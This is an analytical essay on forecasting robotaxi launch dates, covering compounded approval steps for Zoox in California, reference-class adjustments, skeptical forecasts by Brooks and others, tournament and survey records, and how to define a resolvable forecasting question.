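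A company that wants to charge for rides in a vehicle like Zoox's has to complete at least five steps: make the software good enough, build the vehicle, and get approval from NHTSA, the DMV and the CPUC. The three approvals have to come largely in that order. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of taking no longer than planned, and the steps are independent. The chance that all five do so is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

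A manager who is fairly confident in each step should therefore expect to miss the date two times out of three. To have a 90% chance of meeting it, the company would need about 98% confidence in each step.

The steps aren't independent. A serious software fault can delay testing, trigger a federal recall and lead the DMV to suspend a permit, after which authority from the CPUC lapses too. In a simple model of these links, there is a probability *c* that the five steps are either all on time (80%) or all late (20%). Otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two steps is then also *c*, and the chance that everything is on time is 0.8*c* + 0.33(1 − *c*).

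| Correlation between steps | All five on time | All five late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |

Correlation between the steps makes the announced date more likely to hold, but it also makes very long delays more common. If each late step adds six months, the average delay is six months in every row. Many projects are a little late when the steps are independent, whereas under strong correlation most are on time and a few are two and a half years late because all five steps are late together.

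The correlation could also be negative. A company that rushes an application to save time may get more questions from the agency later. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five steps is late every time, so the chance of keeping the date is zero even though each step is 80% likely to be on time.

Doing steps in parallel helps because delays can overlap. If five independent steps ran in parallel and were all due to finish on the same date, the average delay would fall from six months to four. California's rules prevent much of this overlap because each approval depends on the one before it.

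### Adjusting a new date

In November 2026, Zoox announced a Los Angeles waitlist for 2027. Opening a waitlist is easy, so the event worth forecasting is the first free driverless ride for a member of the public who joined it. A generous reading of the announcement sets the end of 2027 as the target for that ride too, which gives Zoox 13 months. The forecast then depends on which earlier promises count as similar.

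| Reference class | Adjustment | First public ride in Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's five city openings of 2026, assuming they were on time | None | By December 2027 |
| Tesla in Austin and Zoox in Las Vegas, by months of delay | Add 5 to 7 months | May to July 2028 |
| The same two, by ratio of actual to promised time | Multiply 13 months by 2.4 to 2.7 | June to October 2029 |
| All eleven promises, by median delay | Add 30 to 37 months | June 2030 to January 2031 |

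The last row is probably too pessimistic. Most of its long delays involved a company's first driverless service or a very large one, while Zoox already gives free rides to the public in two cities and carries employees in Santa Monica. The first row is too optimistic, because Waymo has a far larger fleet than Zoox and much more experience launching in new cities. A sensible range is December 2027 to October 2029, with mid-2028 as the best guess.

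The same classes give a rough estimate of the chance that Zoox will be on time. One of the eleven promises was kept (9%), and adding Waymo's five openings makes it six of 16 (38%). Because Zoox is expanding a service it already runs, its chance is probably closer to 38%, but it is still below 50%.

When the remaining steps are known, counting them is a useful check on a forecast. Zoox aimed to start charging fares in the Bay Area in 2026. If the CPUC takes as long as it did with Cruise and Waymo, the first fare will come between April and August 2027, four to eight months late. The delays in Las Vegas and Austin were five and seven months, within that range. This agreement is encouraging, but it rests on very few cases and assumes that Zoox has applied or soon will.

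### Those who concluded that robotaxis had failed

People who noticed the missed dates could make the opposite mistake of treating a late technology as a failed one. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a June 2023 paper about much more general AI, used self-driving cars as evidence that progress would be slow. It noted that Uber had left the field in 2020 and Lyft in 2021, and that the valuations of self-driving start-ups had fallen 81% in the two years to October 2022. It argued that nobody was better placed to predict success than the companies and their investors.

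Authorities suspended only Cruise, while Waymo kept its permits and continued carrying passengers in San Francisco. But a January 2024 Los Angeles Times column, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, described this as authorities ordering robotaxis off the streets and said skeptics had been "ultimately validated."

The pessimists had good evidence about particular companies. Uber, Lyft and Ford gave up on their original plans, and GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business less than a year after the column appeared. But a company can leave because it has run out of patience or money, or because a rival is ahead, none of which shows that the technology can't work. The fall in valuations was also weak evidence, because investors were turning away from technology companies generally in 2022.

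Waymo has grown quickly since then. In September 2026, its busiest month in California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nationwide, it expanded from five major cities in 2025 to 14 by early September 2026, as Compton reported. People who concluded in 2023 that robotaxis had failed were wrong about whether the service could work and expand.

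The skeptics may still be right about the business. Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Those miles cost money but earn nothing, so the number of rides is a poor measure of profit.

Brooks made a more careful skeptical forecast on January 1, 2018, and has scored it every year since. Most of the predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Brooks predicted that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities wouldn't have driverless taxi services before 2028, and in the summer of 2026 declared that prediction safe in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. That is very probably right, since Waymo would have to more than triple its 14 cities by the end of 2027. But Brooks expected Waymo to reach only ten cities in 2026, and Waymo passed that number within weeks.

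Brooks also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. That prediction looks much weaker, because Waymo's San Francisco service is hard to distinguish from the one Brooks described if services with remote help count. Brooks objects that Waymo relies on remote staff and on gig workers who do jobs such as closing doors, so it hasn't delivered the fully independent cars that companies promised. This is a reasonable complaint about the promises, but Brooks agreed to count services with remote help for the 50-city prediction.

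A forecaster can also get a "no earlier than" prediction right by being too pessimistic. Someone who says a service won't start before 2028 is correct if it starts in 2028, in 2060 or never. Adding a latest year, as Brooks did for a few predictions, makes the forecast a fairer test. In January 2026, Brooks judged that his 2018 predictions had been slightly too optimistic overall.

### The record of outside forecasters

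Forecasting tournaments usually grade predictions by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters in the 2017–18 Good Judgment tournament estimated the chance that Waymo would launch "a driverless transportation service open to the public" before July 2018. Their collective forecast started at about 75% and gradually fell to 15%. The organizers then resolved the question as "yes" on March 13, 2018, which gave the final forecast a very poor score of 0.72 (lower is better). But the rules counted rides for Waymo's invited early riders and allowed an employee in the car outside the driver's seat. Waymo didn't open driverless rides to all its customers until 31 months later. If the question had required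 that, the answer would have been "no" and the same 15% forecast would have scored 0.02.

The crowd did better on legislation, correctly expecting that Congress would not raise the cap on exempt vehicles by the end of 2017, although a House bill would have allowed up to 100,000 a year per manufacturer. Forecasters reasoned that Congress was too busy, a judgment about how legislatures usually behave that required no knowledge of cars.

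Industry insiders surveyed by McKinsey have repeatedly pushed back their expected dates for automated driving. In 2021 they expected robotaxis at large scale in 2026 or later. According to McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, expected dates across all levels of automation had slipped by two to three years by the 2023 survey. Only two years had passed, so the expected dates were, on average, no closer than before. By 2025 most dates had slipped another one to two years, and the forecast for robotaxis was 2030. The latest article gives the 2023 robotaxi forecast as 2029, while the 2023 article gives it as 2030, so that date moved by at most a year between the two surveys.

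The original 2021 forecast is hard to judge because "2026 or later" has no upper limit and "large scale" has no agreed meaning. Readers might disagree about whether Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California qualify as large scale.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It asked them what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in cars that drive themselves within set conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs the panel, put the share at 0.27% in late 2024. The median expert expected 7.3% for 2027, while the superforecaster Dan Mayland expected 2.2%, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

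The two forecasts imply different growth rates. Doubling every year for three years takes 0.27% to 2.2%, and tripling every year takes it to 7.3%. Mayland started from the observed trend of doubling, then considered what could change it, such as a regulatory backlash after a serious accident or Musk turning many existing Teslas into robotaxis at once. Mayland thought the experts had paid too little attention to factories, capital and city-by-city regulation. Both forecasts are precise enough to check once the 2027 figures are available.

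### How to write a question that can be settled

The answer to when robotaxis will arrive depends on what counts as arrival. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, a 2025 paper, models progress toward cars that can drive on all roads in all weather, which no system can yet do. That milestone and a paid robotaxi ride in San Francisco could easily be decades apart.

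Wharton's *Disruption Index Methodology* (2019) describes a tournament in which forecasters predicted whether GM would launch a public ride-hailing service with autonomous vehicles before 2020. The question had separate answers for vehicles with and without steering wheels, which would have distinguished Cruise's converted Bolts from the version GM had asked NHTSA to exempt. But it didn't mention fares or safety drivers, so free rides with an employee at the wheel might have counted as a launch.

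A better question for California would be "Will any company give a paid driverless ride in San Francisco in a vehicle without manual controls before January 1, 2028?" Forecasters need a definition of each term before they answer.

| Term | Definition | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | No steering wheel or pedals fitted during the ride, even temporarily | Whether a Cybercab with clip-on controls counts |
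| Place | The ride starts and ends within San Francisco on public roads | Whether a test track or a ride in another city counts |
| Fare | The passenger pays money for that ride | Whether free pilots or rides covered by promotional credit count |
| Public access | Any adult may sign up; employees and their friends and relatives don't count | Whether rides like those in Santa Monica count |
| Nobody aboard | No company staff in the vehicle or following in another car; remote advice is allowed, but remote driving isn't | Whether monitors, chase cars or remote drivers count |
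| Proof | The company holds the CPUC's driverless deployment permit, and its quarterly report to the commission or two independent news reports confirm a paid ride | Whether a press release is enough |

The question should also have a later date for checking the evidence, such as June 30, 2028, because the CPUC will publish its data for the last quarter of 2027 only after the deadline. A permit alone shouldn't resolve the question, since a company can hold one for months before charging anyone.

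Mayland warned that with a poorly defined question "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions." The definitions above would also let someone compare a company's promise with a forecaster's estimate. Reports of Zoox's 2018 promise for San Francisco, for example, did not make clear whether free rides would fulfill it.
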